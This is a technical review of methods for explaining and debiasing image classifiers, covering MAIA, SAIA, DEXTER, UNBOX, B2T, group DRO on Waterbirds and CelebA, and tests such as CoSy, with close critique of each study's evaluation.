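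Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 85 synthetic units whose correct descriptions were known. Each unit combines an object detector and a segmentation model that respond to a chosen text. Some units respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as dogs or instruments, and some to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Crowd workers saw the correct description and chose which of two others matched it better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, an older model that captions the photographs that activate a unit most, in 73% of comparisons, and to those of human experts using the same tools in 53%. The experts described only about 21 of the units, and ten workers judged each comparison, so the sampling error is around three percentage points and MAIA and the experts are effectively tied.

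Every synthetic unit responds to something with a name, because the detector needs text input. The test therefore excluded units that respond to edges or wheel-and-spoke patterns, which are probably the hardest to describe in words.

For real units, the researchers turned each description into image prompts that should activate the unit and neutral prompts that should not. They pooled the prompts from MAIA, MILAN and the experts, and a language model chose the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least. DALL·E 3 then generated the images. The table shows mean activations for 100 units per network, or for a quarter of those units in the experts' case. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match units with words and runs no experiments.

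| Descriptions from | ResNet-152, matching images | ResNet-152, neutral images | CLIP ResNet-50, matching images | CLIP ResNet-50, neutral images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 | 1.42 | 2.79 | 1.74 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 | 1.14 | 3.36 | 1.55 |
| MAIA | 3.50 | 1.33 | 3.41 | 1.75 |
| Human experts | 4.15 | 1.34 | 3.29 | 1.89 |

MAIA clearly beats MILAN, but on ResNet-152 its advantage over CLIP-Dissect disappears once the neutral activations are subtracted, which leaves 2.17 for MAIA and 2.23 for CLIP-Dissect. MAIA did much better on DINO, a transformer trained without labels, where its matching images produced an average activation of 1.93, compared with 0.44 for CLIP-Dissect. The experiments seem to help with some networks but add little for others.

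The results were poor in early layers. In the first residual block of ResNet-152, MAIA's matching images averaged 0.78 and its neutral ones 0.69. The experts' matching images averaged 0.46, below their neutral images at 0.64. A better language model may not help much if people with the same tools can't describe these units either, though the experts covered only about four units in that block.

Pooling the methods' prompts can reveal that a description is incomplete. If one method's description covers only trains and another's also covers dogs, a dog picture may end up among the first method's neutral images and activate the unit. Pooling will rarely reveal a meaning that every method misses.

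MAIA also judged whether units were spurious, and the researchers tested these judgments by measuring their effect on accuracy. They trained a network on pictures of four dog breeds, each with its own typical background, and changed the pairings in the test set. MAIA examined 50 informative units and kept 22 that seemed to respond to one breed on any background. A simple classifier using only those 22 units was 83.7% accurate on the test set, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 units chosen by a statistical method from the same data. This is stronger evidence than agreement with human labels, because keeping the wrong units would have hurt accuracy. However, the task suited MAIA, because it was given the possible breeds and backgrounds, and the dataset's pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is closely related to MAIA's own image generator.

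### Where MAIA fails

Some of MAIA's failures come from its image tools. Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes drew a flag when asked for a flagpole without one. This could spoil the obvious follow-up to DiffExplainer's "flagpole" result, which would be to remove the flag. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL·E 3 raised the mean activation from 3.56 to 4.64 on the ResNet-152 units that the experts had also described. Part of this gain may be because the evaluation also used DALL·E 3.

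Rott Shaham and colleagues also report confirmation bias in MAIA. In one case, it generated an underwater image that activated the unit more than any of the ImageNet photographs did, then stopped and returned a description specific to that image. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it includes an instruction to update hypotheses only if activations are higher than before. Under that rule, a failed prediction has little effect on the hypothesis, and the experiments become a search for the maximum activation again. The researchers conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision.

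The computation MAIA needs also limits its use. *AnyBottle* (2026), which still uses MAIA to label units, lets the agent run for 25 rounds per unit before prompting it to conclude. At that limit, labeling all 2,048 units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 would take 51,200 rounds, while explaining only the five strongest units of a class would take at most 125.

### Newer work on units and agents

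*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the most popular ways of describing units in two vision models. Earlier studies mostly asked people whether a description fits the images that activate a unit most. This misses cases where the description doesn't fit images that activate the unit more weakly, or where it fits many images that don't activate the unit. This study instead estimated the correlation, across a whole dataset, between the unit's activation and the presence of the described concept.

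Linear Explanations was the best method overall by this measure, beating recent methods based on language models, including MAIA. It describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, which suits units with several meanings better than a single word does. Oikarinen and a co-author also developed Linear Explanations, so the comparison is not independent. But the concern about top activations applies to DiffExplainer and DEXTER, since both describe only the upper end of a unit's activation range.

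*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines an agent that analyzes circuits, which are groups of connected components inside a network. It reports that the outputs of such agents can vary substantially between runs and that apparent agreement with human explanations can hide deeper problems. MAIA tied with the experts on units with known answers, which avoids part of this difficulty, but on real units an agent and an expert could agree and both be wrong.

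*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* presents SAIA, the successor to MAIA, which works on class or concept scores instead of hidden units. One of its experiments is still directly relevant to units with several meanings. It tested SAIA on ten artificial detectors that each depend on two attributes. Five needed both, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and five responded strongly to either. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five detectors that needed both, and in one of the five that responded to either. An agent in the style of MAIA, with the same tools and language model, never found both.

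SAIA's developers think it does badly on "either" cases because it stops after finding one attribute. Its self-check probably makes this worse. If SAIA concludes that the detector responds to wooden benches, it compares them with benches of other materials. Few of those will be on a beach, so most score low and the conclusion passes the check. A better procedure would keep the first attribute out of the pictures and search again, in this case among metal and plastic benches. For a hidden unit, this would mean keeping trains out of the images as well as the prompt, but a list of forbidden words can't guarantee that the images contain no trains.

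## From words and images to bias reports and debiasing

A prompt search produces a few words and a set of images, which must then be interpreted to make a claim about the classifier. DiffExplainer leaves this step to the person viewing the images, while DEXTER has a language model write a report on each class. DEXTER and UNBOX also use the words to sort a dataset into subgroups, then retrain the classifier to reduce its mistakes on the subgroups it used to get wrong.

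### How DEXTER writes a report

The procedure has four steps:

1. Search for up to 5,000 steps with a prompt of several words, and keep 50 images that the classifier assigns to the target class.
2. Have ChatGPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that can view images, describe each one in a sentence.
3. Give the class name and the captions to another instance of the same model, which works out the attributes that seem to matter to the classifier.
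4. Have it write a report that ends with a verdict, biased or not biased, and the reasons for it.

The report writer never sees the images, so it can only find what the captions mention. The captioning instructions ask for the ethnicity and age of any person in the image. Almost every caption of a face will therefore mention ethnicity, which is likely to end up in the report whether or not it affects the classifier. The instructions don't ask for gender, but captions will usually reveal it through words like "man" and "woman".

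The writer also has nothing to compare the captions with. Suppose that 35 of the 50 captions mention a man. This suggests that the classifier favours men if the generator produces men half the time for similar prompts, but not if it produces them 70% of the time. Any images that the classifier rejected during the search could serve as a baseline, and captioning 50 of them would take very little work.

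The instructions don't define "biased" either. A class could be judged biased because the classifier relies on the background, because the images lack diversity, or because the language model associates the class name with a stereotype. Carnemolla and colleagues compared verdicts for four ImageNet classifiers. "Lion" was judged unbiased in all four and the baseball player class biased in all four, while "jeep" was judged biased in a standard ResNet-50 but not in the robust one. They suggest that the baseball result reflects a bias in ImageNet itself. That is possible, but all the reports depend on the same image generator, captioner and report writer, so the shared verdict could also come from one of these.

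### The FairFace gender experiment

To test the reports on a known bias, Carnemolla and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks to distinguish faces aged 20–29 from faces aged 50–59. One network learned from a balanced part of FairFace, with equal numbers of men and women in both age groups. The other learned from a set with too many men among the younger faces and too many women among the older ones. DEXTER wrote a report on each class of each network, and the team evaluated the four reports in several ways:

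| Measure | 20–29, biased | 20–29, balanced | 50–59, biased | 50–59, balanced | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 3.89 | 4.10 | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Language model's rating (1 to 5) | 4.29 | 4.80 | 4.63 | 4.19 | 4.48 |
| Language model's consistency rating (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.80 | 3.66 | 3.68 | 4.19 |
| Similarity to a report on training images | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

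All four verdicts were right, although the one on the biased 20–29 class was only that it "may exhibit some bias". This is encouraging, but guessing would also get all four right about 6% of the time.

The human ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the 100 crowd workers were told the answer in the question. For the biased network, they read that the training set had too many men and were asked whether the report accurately identified the presence of gender bias. For the balanced network, they read that men and women were equally represented and were asked about the absence of bias. A high rating therefore shows that people who already knew about the bias could recognize it in the report, not that they would have learned about it from the report.

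The language model that rated the reports received the same instructions as the workers. Carnemolla and colleagues describe its ratings as statistically equivalent to the human ones, within a margin of half a point. But the two means differ by 0.47, and by 0.91 for the balanced 20–29 report, so the agreement seems weaker than they suggest.

The question about gender bias also gave the workers little reason to penalize other claims. The report on the biased 20–29 class lists three supposed biases. The first is skin tone, because the captions often mention light brown and medium brown skin, and the second is idealized facial features. The gender bias, the only one the researchers had introduced, comes last and is worded cautiously, as a "slight focus" on male subjects. The network may respond to skin tone, but nobody tested this. The first two findings could also come from the captioner, which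 was instructed to describe ethnicity, or from the generator, which tends to draw faces in certain ways. An auditor who didn't know which bias the researchers had introduced would probably have investigated skin tone first.

The report on the biased 50–59 class contains a more interesting mistake. It notes that the images mostly show youthful features and female subjects, and attributes the youthful features to social standards that equate youth with attractiveness. The training set suggests a much simpler explanation. If the network learned that women tend to belong to the older group, it could classify a picture of a young woman as "50–59" because of her gender. The captions apparently contained good evidence of this shortcut, but the language model treated it as a separate problem with a sociological cause. The language model had the name of this class but not of the other one, 20–29,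 which would have made the connection easier to see.

The similarity score compares each report with one that the same pipeline generated about training images. The average is 0.90, but the two reports would resemble each other even if their conclusions differed, because they come from the same pipeline and share a structure and a class name. A useful control would compare the report on the biased network with one on the balanced training images. If that similarity were also about 0.90, the score would contain almost no information about bias.

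A blind test would be more convincing. Researchers could train a dozen networks with different biases, including some that people don't expect, such as glasses or background colour. Raters would then read each report and pick the network's bias from a list. Carnemolla and colleagues did run one check that doesn't depend on opinions. They took cues from reports on ImageNet classes, added them to prompts, and measured how often the classifier chose the target class.

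### Waterbirds and CelebA

Using the words to find slices doesn't require a written report. A slice is a subgroup of a dataset on which a classifier does worse than on the rest. Researchers often test slice-finding methods on two tasks with known weak spots.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The classifier has to tell water birds from land birds. The background usually matches the bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. The paper also uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to test whether a classifier can recognize blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.

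Each task has four groups, one for each combination of the label and the misleading attribute. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier performs worst. With ordinary training, a classifier reaches 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but only 62.6% on the worst group. On CelebA, the average is 94.9% and the worst group is at 47.7%, slightly below random guessing. The averages stay high because the affected groups are small.

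### Words from errors and words from a search

B2T, short for Bias-to-Text, finds words for these groups in the classifier's mistakes on real photographs. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, take the validation images of a class that the classifier gets wrong, caption them and extract common keywords. They then use CLIP to compute a score for each keyword $a$:

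$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $D_{\text{wrong}}$ and $D_{\text{correct}}$ are the misclassified and correctly classified images of that class, and sim is the average similarity between the keyword and the images. Words such as "bird" fit both sets about equally well, so they get a low score. DEXTER's report writer lacks this kind of comparison.

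For blond hair, the top keyword was "man". The classifier recognized 86.0% of all blond people in the validation set but only 38.2% of those who matched this keyword. For water birds, accuracy was about 75% for the whole class but 61.5% for the subgroup that matched "forest". The main keywords don't seem to depend on the captioning model, since all five models that Kim and colleagues tried produced "man", "forest" and "beach". Less common words, such as "lake", came from only one of them.

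Kim and colleagues also used CLIP itself to classify ImageNet photographs of ants, which it often mistook for other insects. It classified 30.0% of the photographs correctly overall but 20.9% of those that matched the keyword "flower", which it tended to label "bee". CLIP is a different classifier from those DiffExplainer examined, but this result supports the link between flowers and "bee" with real photographs.

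DEXTER, by contrast, searches for whatever raises a class score, so it finds the typical surroundings of a class rather than the unusual ones that cause errors. For land birds it returned words such as "woods", whereas B2T's keywords for misclassified land birds include "ocean" and "beach". Both sets of words show the same dependence on the background, but DEXTER's don't directly identify the images that the classifier will get wrong.

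With Waterbirds, this causes no difficulty because the words for one class describe the unusual setting of the other. CelebA is less symmetrical. DEXTER's words for "blond" were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", only two of which relate to gender. Carnemolla and colleagues left the word list for the other class blank, following Kim and colleagues, who had compared "man" with an empty text. So the search finds "woman", but a person chose what to compare it with.

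UNBOX gets its words for these tasks differently than in its usual search. Carnemolla and colleagues start it from "a picture of a bird" or "a picture of a celebrity" instead of a random object, which gives UNBOX the domain from the beginning. Assuming the domain is known is reasonable for an audit, since the purpose of a commercial classifier is rarely secret. Whenever an image activates the class with high confidence, the vision-language model LLaVA writes five short descriptions of it. UNBOX counts the descriptions over the whole search and keeps the most frequent ones, which include "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds.

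These words have weaker support than the ones UNBOX normally returns, because UNBOX doesn't test them one at a time. A description may be frequent only because of how the generator draws birds. For example, the generator may often put a small bird on a branch even if branches don't affect the classifier's output. Comparing the descriptions with those of images that scored low would help, for the same reason as in DEXTER's reports.

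### Assigning images to slices

Once the words are available, CLIP does the sorting. DEXTER encodes each of the four words for a class with CLIP's text encoder and averages the results into one vector:

$$\bar{t}_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_{c,i}$$

Here $t_{c,i}$ is the vector for the $i$-th word of class $c$, and $k$ is 4. CLIP's image encoder turns each training image into a vector, and DEXTER measures how similar that vector is to each class's average. If an image is closer to the other class's average than to its own, DEXTER puts it in the slice where the classifier is likely to fail.

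In an invented example, a photograph labelled "water bird" has a similarity of 0.21 to the average of the words for water birds, such as "sea", and 0.24 to the average of the words for land birds, such as "woods". The second similarity is higher, so DEXTER assigns the photograph to the group of water birds on land. Because each bird's label is already known, this one comparison is enough to divide the dataset into four groups.

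The sorting is limited by how accurately CLIP recognizes the background, but it works about equally well with words from B2T or DEXTER. On the harder of the two classes, the F1 score was 0.75 with B2T's words and 0.76 with DEXTER's.

### Retraining on the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images. The 56 water birds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a network can neglect them at almost no cost. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss on the group that currently does worst:

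$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\left[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $g$ for a group, $\hat{P}_g$ for the training images in that group, and $\ell$ for the loss on an image $x$ with label $y$. If the 56 images have the highest average loss, training targets that loss next, however few they are. The method needs group labels during training but not afterwards.

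Sagawa and colleagues found that this isn't enough for a large network, which can memorize the whole training set. Even the worst group's training loss is then close to zero, so there is nothing left for the new objective to improve. On CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy on test images. Preventing memorization with a much stronger penalty on large weights raised group DRO's accuracy to 86.7%, while ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8%. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

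### Debiasing results

The table compares classifiers after ordinary training with classifiers retrained by group DRO using group labels from different sources. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 62.6 | 97.3 | 47.7 | 94.9 |
| DEXTER | 90.5 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
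| UNBOX | 88.6 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| B2T | 90.7 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| True group labels | 89.9 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |

Every source of groups greatly improves accuracy on the worst group but lowers average accuracy by about two to six points. The words are good enough to replace the true group labels on these two tasks. The differences among the last four rows are much less informative. Results with the true labels vary by 1.3 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA, so DEXTER's lead over those results could be chance. Kim and colleagues also copied the baseline figures from an earlier paper, and the same figures reappear in the comparisons for DEXTER and UNBOX. The retrained classifiers may therefore differ in their training settings as well as in their group labels. LADDER, another method that uses a language model to look for slices in the dataset, reached 92.4 on the worst group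 in Waterbirds and 89.2 in CelebA.

Worst-group accuracy is also not very sensitive to the quality of the words. When Kim and colleagues added the useless keyword "face" to "man" on CelebA, it only fell from 90.4 to 90.0. They see this as a strength, since a nonsensical keyword does no harm. But it means that a list with one good word can score as well as a list of good words. For example, DEXTER's "person" and "head" probably contribute nothing to its 91.3.

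Other parts of the procedure may account for some of the gains. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that balancing the classes and groups, by leaving out some images or giving others more weight, was enough to match the best specialized methods of the time. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing among trained models than for training them. In B2T's experiments, Kim and colleagues chose the training settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images. If they measured this with the true group labels, the final classifier benefited from the information that the words are meant to replace.

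A comparison with words that someone simply guesses is missing. Water and land are easy to guess from the names "water bird" and "land bird", and asking a language model about likely biases in recognizing blond hair might well turn up gender. Running the same sorting and retraining with such guesses would show how much the search adds. Some evidence suggests that specific words help. When Kim and colleagues added words to the prompts that CLIP uses to classify Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.7% with generic group names and to 61.7% with B2T's keywords. But that experiment involved no retraining, so the quality of the words may matter more there than in group DRO.

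Sorting images is also unusually easy with two classes, because an image that doesn't match the words for its own class can be compared with the words for the only other class. ImageNet has 999 other classes, and it isn't obvious which of them a dog sled without snow should resemble. Kim and colleagues tried B2T on photographs of cats and dogs with misleading indoor and outdoor settings. In the most biased version with two classes, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.5% to 51.6%. With ten classes, it rose only from 63.2% to 65.2%, although using the true labels gave only 66.3%.

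### How much of this works without data

DEXTER and UNBOX need no data to find the words, although their own comparisons list them as needing no data without that qualification. Sorting and retraining both require the training images and their class labels. A customer who can only query a commercial classifier could run UNBOX's search but couldn't retrain the classifier. The 88.6 and 90.0 are results for new classifiers that the researchers trained themselves.

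Anyone who has the data for retraining could usually run B2T instead. Captioning the 19,867 CelebA validation images took about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and B2T works with photographs, so an image generator's own biases don't affect the result. But B2T depends on its captioner, which produced nonsense such as "broken nose" for chest X-rays. DEXTER and UNBOX also rely on general-purpose models to describe images, and would probably need specialized ones for medical images.

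Searching without data makes more sense when the auditor and the owner of the classifier are different people. An auditor could report that "woman" raises the score for blond hair, and the owner could then use the word to sort the training images. It could also help when the available photographs don't include the kind of image that the classifier gets wrong. B2T detects the problem with blond men from the classifier's mistakes on them, so it would miss the problem if the validation set had no blond men. A prompt search could still return "woman", because it can generate the images that the dataset lacks.

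## Testing whether an explanation is right

An explanation such as "water activates the snorkel class" contains three claims. The first is that the classifier predicts "snorkel" for images generated from the word "water". The second is that the water causes this prediction, rather than the divers and fish that the generator adds. The third is that real photographs of water have the same effect. A prompt can reliably activate the class even if its words describe the wrong part of the image, and an explanation that is correct for generated images may not apply to photographs. Most published tests check only whether the generated images activate the target class.

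### The activation score

The activation score tests this directly. It is the percentage of 100 generated images that the classifier assigns to the target class, so it counts only the top prediction. If flowers raise the probability of "bee" from 0.1% to 30% while another class gets 40%, the image counts as a failure, although the flowers clearly matter. The score also depends on how well the generator depicts the subject. On the robust ResNet-50, "A picture of a lion" scores 100 and "A picture of a howler monkey" scores 0. The classifier may be bad at recognizing howler monkeys, or Stable Diffusion 1.4 may be bad at generating them.

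Carnemolla and colleagues compared four kinds of prompts on the 30 Salient ImageNet classes they also used for DEXTER's ablations. The table shows mean activation scores with standard deviations across classes.

| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.06 ± 38.86 | 86.40 ± 23.83 | 64.73 |
| ChatGPT description | 41.20 ± 40.78 | 78.53 ± 34.02 | 59.87 |
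| DiffExplainer captions | 33.20 ± 41.07 | 47.66 ± 44.80 | 39.83 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 ± 31.20 | 87.86 ± 15.14 | 75.43 |

The DiffExplainer row is not a fair test of that method's search. DiffExplainer optimizes a soft prompt, and a caption can't express all the information in a soft prompt. The low score shows that captioning loses information, but images generated from the soft prompts themselves might score much higher.

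DEXTER's advantage over the class name is 19.94 points on the spurious classes. With 15 classes, the standard error of this difference, treating the two sets of scores as independent, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{38.86^2 + 31.20^2}{15}} \approx 12.9$$

The gain is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. On the core classes, the gain is 1.46 points with a standard error of about 7.3, so it is not evidence of a difference. DEXTER had little room to improve there, because the class name already scored 100 for eight of the 15 classes.

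A paired test would be more sensitive, because both prompts were used on the same classes and some classes are much harder than others. Carnemolla and colleagues don't give one. However, they list the class-name score for every class, and they give DEXTER's score for eight classes in a separate check of the generator's randomness. These eight can be paired:

| Class | Type | Class name | DEXTER | Difference |
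|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volleyball | Spurious | 66 | 55.3 | −10.7 |
| Ski | Spurious | 56 | 79.0 | +23.0 |
| Miniskirt | Spurious | 19 | 96.7 | +77.7 |
| Patio | Spurious | 100 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Lion | Core | 100 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Cello | Core | 100 | 95.7 | −4.3 |
| Cowboy boot | Core | 83 | 86.7 | +3.7 |
| Library | Core | 76 | 95.7 | +19.7 |

The mean gain is 13.6 points, with a standard error of about 10. Without "miniskirt", the mean gain would be 4.5 points. DEXTER also averaged 82.7 on the four spurious classes here, compared with 63.0 on all 15. So DEXTER finds much better prompts for a few classes, but it isn't clear that it beats the class name on average.

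A prompt doesn't really need to beat the class name, though. DEXTER doesn't start from the name, so reaching a similar score shows that the search works. For an explanation, it matters more which words reach that score. If a prompt scores 63 without mentioning the object, and the object doesn't appear in the images, the classifier has a shortcut. When the prompt names the object, the same score shows only that the classifier can recognize it. For example, DEXTER's run for "patio" ended at the word "patio", so the perfect score for that class isn't evidence of a bias.

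The comparison is also uneven because DEXTER tries at least 1,000 images per class before it settles on a prompt, while the class name gets one attempt. It would be fairer to compare DEXTER with the baseline suggested earlier for UNBOX, in which a language model writes many descriptions without feedback and the best one is picked.

### The cue test

To check whether DEXTER's written reports describe something real, Carnemolla and colleagues had GPT-4o mini extract up to five visual cues, each a short phrase, from the report on each class. They added these cues to the class name, as in "A picture of a snorkel mask with young individuals and sharks", generated 100 images, and compared their activation score with that of images generated from the class name alone. They counted a cue as grounded if it raised the score.

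The mean rose from 64.73 to 81.06, a gain of 16.33 points (95% confidence interval 7.43 to 25.24), and this time the test is paired. The score rose for 20 of the 21 classes that started below the maximum of 100. The exception was "rifle", where cues such as "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the score from 85 to 68. Of the nine classes that started at 100, seven stayed there and two fell.

This is good evidence that the cues make the generated images more effective. The reason could be that the classifier responds to the cue itself, or that the cue helps the generator draw the object. For example, "A picture of a puck" scores 0, perhaps because "puck" is ambiguous or because the generator draws it too small to recognize. Adding "ice hockey gameplay and player confrontations" raises the score to 79. The classifier may be using the rink and the players as a shortcut, or the generator may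 now be drawing a recognizable hockey puck. An auditor would report a bias only in the first case.

The largest gain has the same problem. Adding "women wearing miniskirts" to "A picture of a miniskirt" raises the score of 19 by 81 points. The classifier may respond to the women, or it may recognize a skirt more easily when someone is wearing it. Several other cues, such as "striped fur" for the tiger and "various types of boots" for the cowboy boot, describe the object itself, so they can't reveal anything about its surroundings.

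Most of the gain comes from the spurious classes, where the mean rose by roughly 28 points, compared with roughly 4 for the core classes. One would expect this if the classifier relies on context for the spurious classes. But these classes also include most of the ambiguous names, such as "space bar" and "horizontal bar", where extra detail in the prompt helps a generator most.

"Space bar" is the oddest case. Its score rose from 6 to 57, even though its cues, "grid layouts with framed artworks and black-and-white imagery", don't mention a keyboard. If the images show framed pictures on a wall, the classifier has an unexpected shortcut. If they show keyboards, because the generator produces them when a grid is combined with the words "space bar", there may be no shortcut. Looking at the images would probably be enough to find out.

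Three additional sets of images would separate the two explanations for most classes:

- Images from the cue without the class name, such as "ice hockey gameplay". A high score would show that the cue works even if nobody asks for a puck, though someone would still have to check that no puck is visible.
- Images from the class name with cues from another class. If these also raise the score, any additional detail may help.
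- Images from the class name alone, from which a person removes all those that don't show the object. If the remaining images score high, the problem was the drawing.

The ChatGPT descriptions are a rough version of the second check. They scored slightly below the class name, so a longer description doesn't automatically help.

### Measures that don't query the classifier

Carnemolla and colleagues also compared the quality of DEXTER's and DiffExplainer's images using CLIP-IQA. This score uses CLIP to measure whether an image is closer to "Good photo." or "Bad photo." DEXTER's images averaged 0.94 and DiffExplainer's 0.89. Better image quality makes an explanation easier to read, but measuring it tests none of the three claims, because a high-quality image can still misrepresent the classifier.

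In a user study, 100 crowd workers saw an image generated for a hidden unit next to a photograph with the unit's region highlighted, and chose what kind of similarity they saw, if any. They chose similarity in meaning or context more often for DEXTER's images, and similarity in shape, colour or texture more often for DiffExplainer's. They also answered "none" less often for DEXTER's. The two sets of answers differed statistically significantly (p = 0.032). The study connects the generated images to real photographs only through a heatmap, as did DiffExplainer's study with students. A match in meaning also isn't always better, since some units detect textures.

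Carnemolla and colleagues compare UNBOX with DEXTER and two older methods, CLIP-Dissect and WWW, which use photographs to explain individual units. They take five words per class from each method and score how well the words match the class name, training captions and validation photographs, as in UNBOX's ablation. CLIP-Dissect shows the same photographs to the classifier and to CLIP, then gives each unit the word whose CLIP similarity to the photographs best follows the unit's activation. WWW also assigns words to units, and combines them with heatmaps and an estimate of how much each unit contributes to a prediction.

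Neither CLIP-Dissect nor WWW explains a class as a whole, so Carnemolla and colleagues combined each method's words for four units in the penultimate layer with its word for the class's own output unit. The words came from a vocabulary of about 20,000 for CLIP-Dissect and 80,000 for WWW.

| Method | Name, ResNet-50 | Name, ViT | Captions, ResNet-50 | Captions, ViT | Photographs, ResNet-50 | Photographs, ViT |
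|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

UNBOX beats DEXTER in every column, although it uses only output probabilities. On ViT, UNBOX scores best for names and captions, but WWW scores far higher for photographs. Small differences mean little with 30 classes. The result for random words suggests that the score is the share of classes that a method's words match correctly. If so, UNBOX's lead of 0.04 over WWW on ResNet-50 names is about one class.

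None of the three comparisons uses the classifier's responses. For example, in the comparison with photographs, Carnemolla and colleagues scored two sets of words as references. The true class names reached 0.90, and the keywords from the training captions reached 0.76. Both scores are the same for ResNet-50 and ViT because the scoring doesn't involve the classifier. The comparison shows whether the words suit photographs of the class, but not whether those photographs activate the classifier because of what the words describe.

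Comparing words with the class name penalizes correct findings such as "water" for "snorkel", because "water" may be closer to the name of another class. A program that ignored the classifier and always returned the class name would get a perfect score. The problem is serious here because all five labelled units are spurious for half of the 30 classes. Scoring the two halves separately would help distinguish shortcuts from failed searches. If UNBOX matched the names of most core classes and missed those of spurious ones, its misses could well be shortcuts. Misses spread evenly over both halves would look more like failed searches.

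Testing against keywords from captions is less strict, since captions of snorkel photographs will often mention water. But it gives credit for any typical feature of the class, including ones the classifier ignores. If most photographs of snorkels showed people smiling, "smile" would count in a method's favour even if the classifier didn't respond to smiles.

CLIP-Dissect and WWW have another advantage with photographs, because they select words using the same validation photographs as the test. If the classifier is accurate, photographs of tigers activate the "tiger" output unit most, and CLIP will match them with the word "tiger". But the other four of the five words come from hidden units, and if those words are poor, they may outweigh the good one. This could explain why CLIP-Dissect does so badly on ViT.

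The comparison between UNBOX and DEXTER doesn't isolate the effect of searching without gradients either. UNBOX also uses a newer image generator, a much larger language model, a separate test for single words and far more computing time per class. Any of these could explain the difference between 0.64 and 0.47. Running UNBOX with DEXTER's generator would at least show how much the generator matters.

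### CoSy

The activation score doesn't work for hidden units, because a hidden unit is never the classifier's "answer". Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, propose a test that works for any unit:

1. Generate a set of images from the words that are supposed to explain the unit.
2. Measure the unit's activation on these images and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

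For the comparison, they use two scores:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j], \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{s_a}$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the activations on the control photographs and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ are those on the generated images. The bars denote means, and $s_a$ is the standard deviation of the control activations. The AUC is the chance that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 means the words are no better than random. MAD, the mean activation difference, measures the size of the effect relative to the unit's usual variation, so units with different scales can be compared.

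Reporting both AUC and MAD would expose a prompt that works only occasionally, because the two scores can rank such a prompt differently. The section on hidden units compared a prompt whose four images activate a unit at 12, 0, 0 and 0 with one whose images all activate it at 2. If the control photographs all have activations between 0.5 and 1.5, the first prompt has an AUC of 0.25 and the second has an AUC of 1. MAD is still higher for the first prompt because it depends on the mean.

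Kopf and colleagues checked the test on 50 output units in each of four ImageNet classifiers, where the right word for each unit is known. The average AUC was at least 0.98 for every classifier with the true class name, and between 0.44 and 0.49 with random class names. Generated images activated the units slightly more than photographs of the same class, but the two distributions largely overlapped. This supports using generated images for typical examples of a class. It gives less support for using them to study rare errors, where Metzen and colleagues found that error rates on photographs were far from those on generated images.

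Next, they tested descriptions of 50 units in the second-to-last layer of several networks. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect had an AUC of 0.95, and MILAN had 0.44, which is no better than chance. INVERT had 0.96, but this score may favour it because it uses AUC to choose among the dataset's own labels. On ViT-B/16, CLIP-Dissect fell to 0.78, which fits its poor results on ViT in the UNBOX comparison. But it reached 0.95 on DINO, which is also a transformer, so the architecture alone can't explain the drop.

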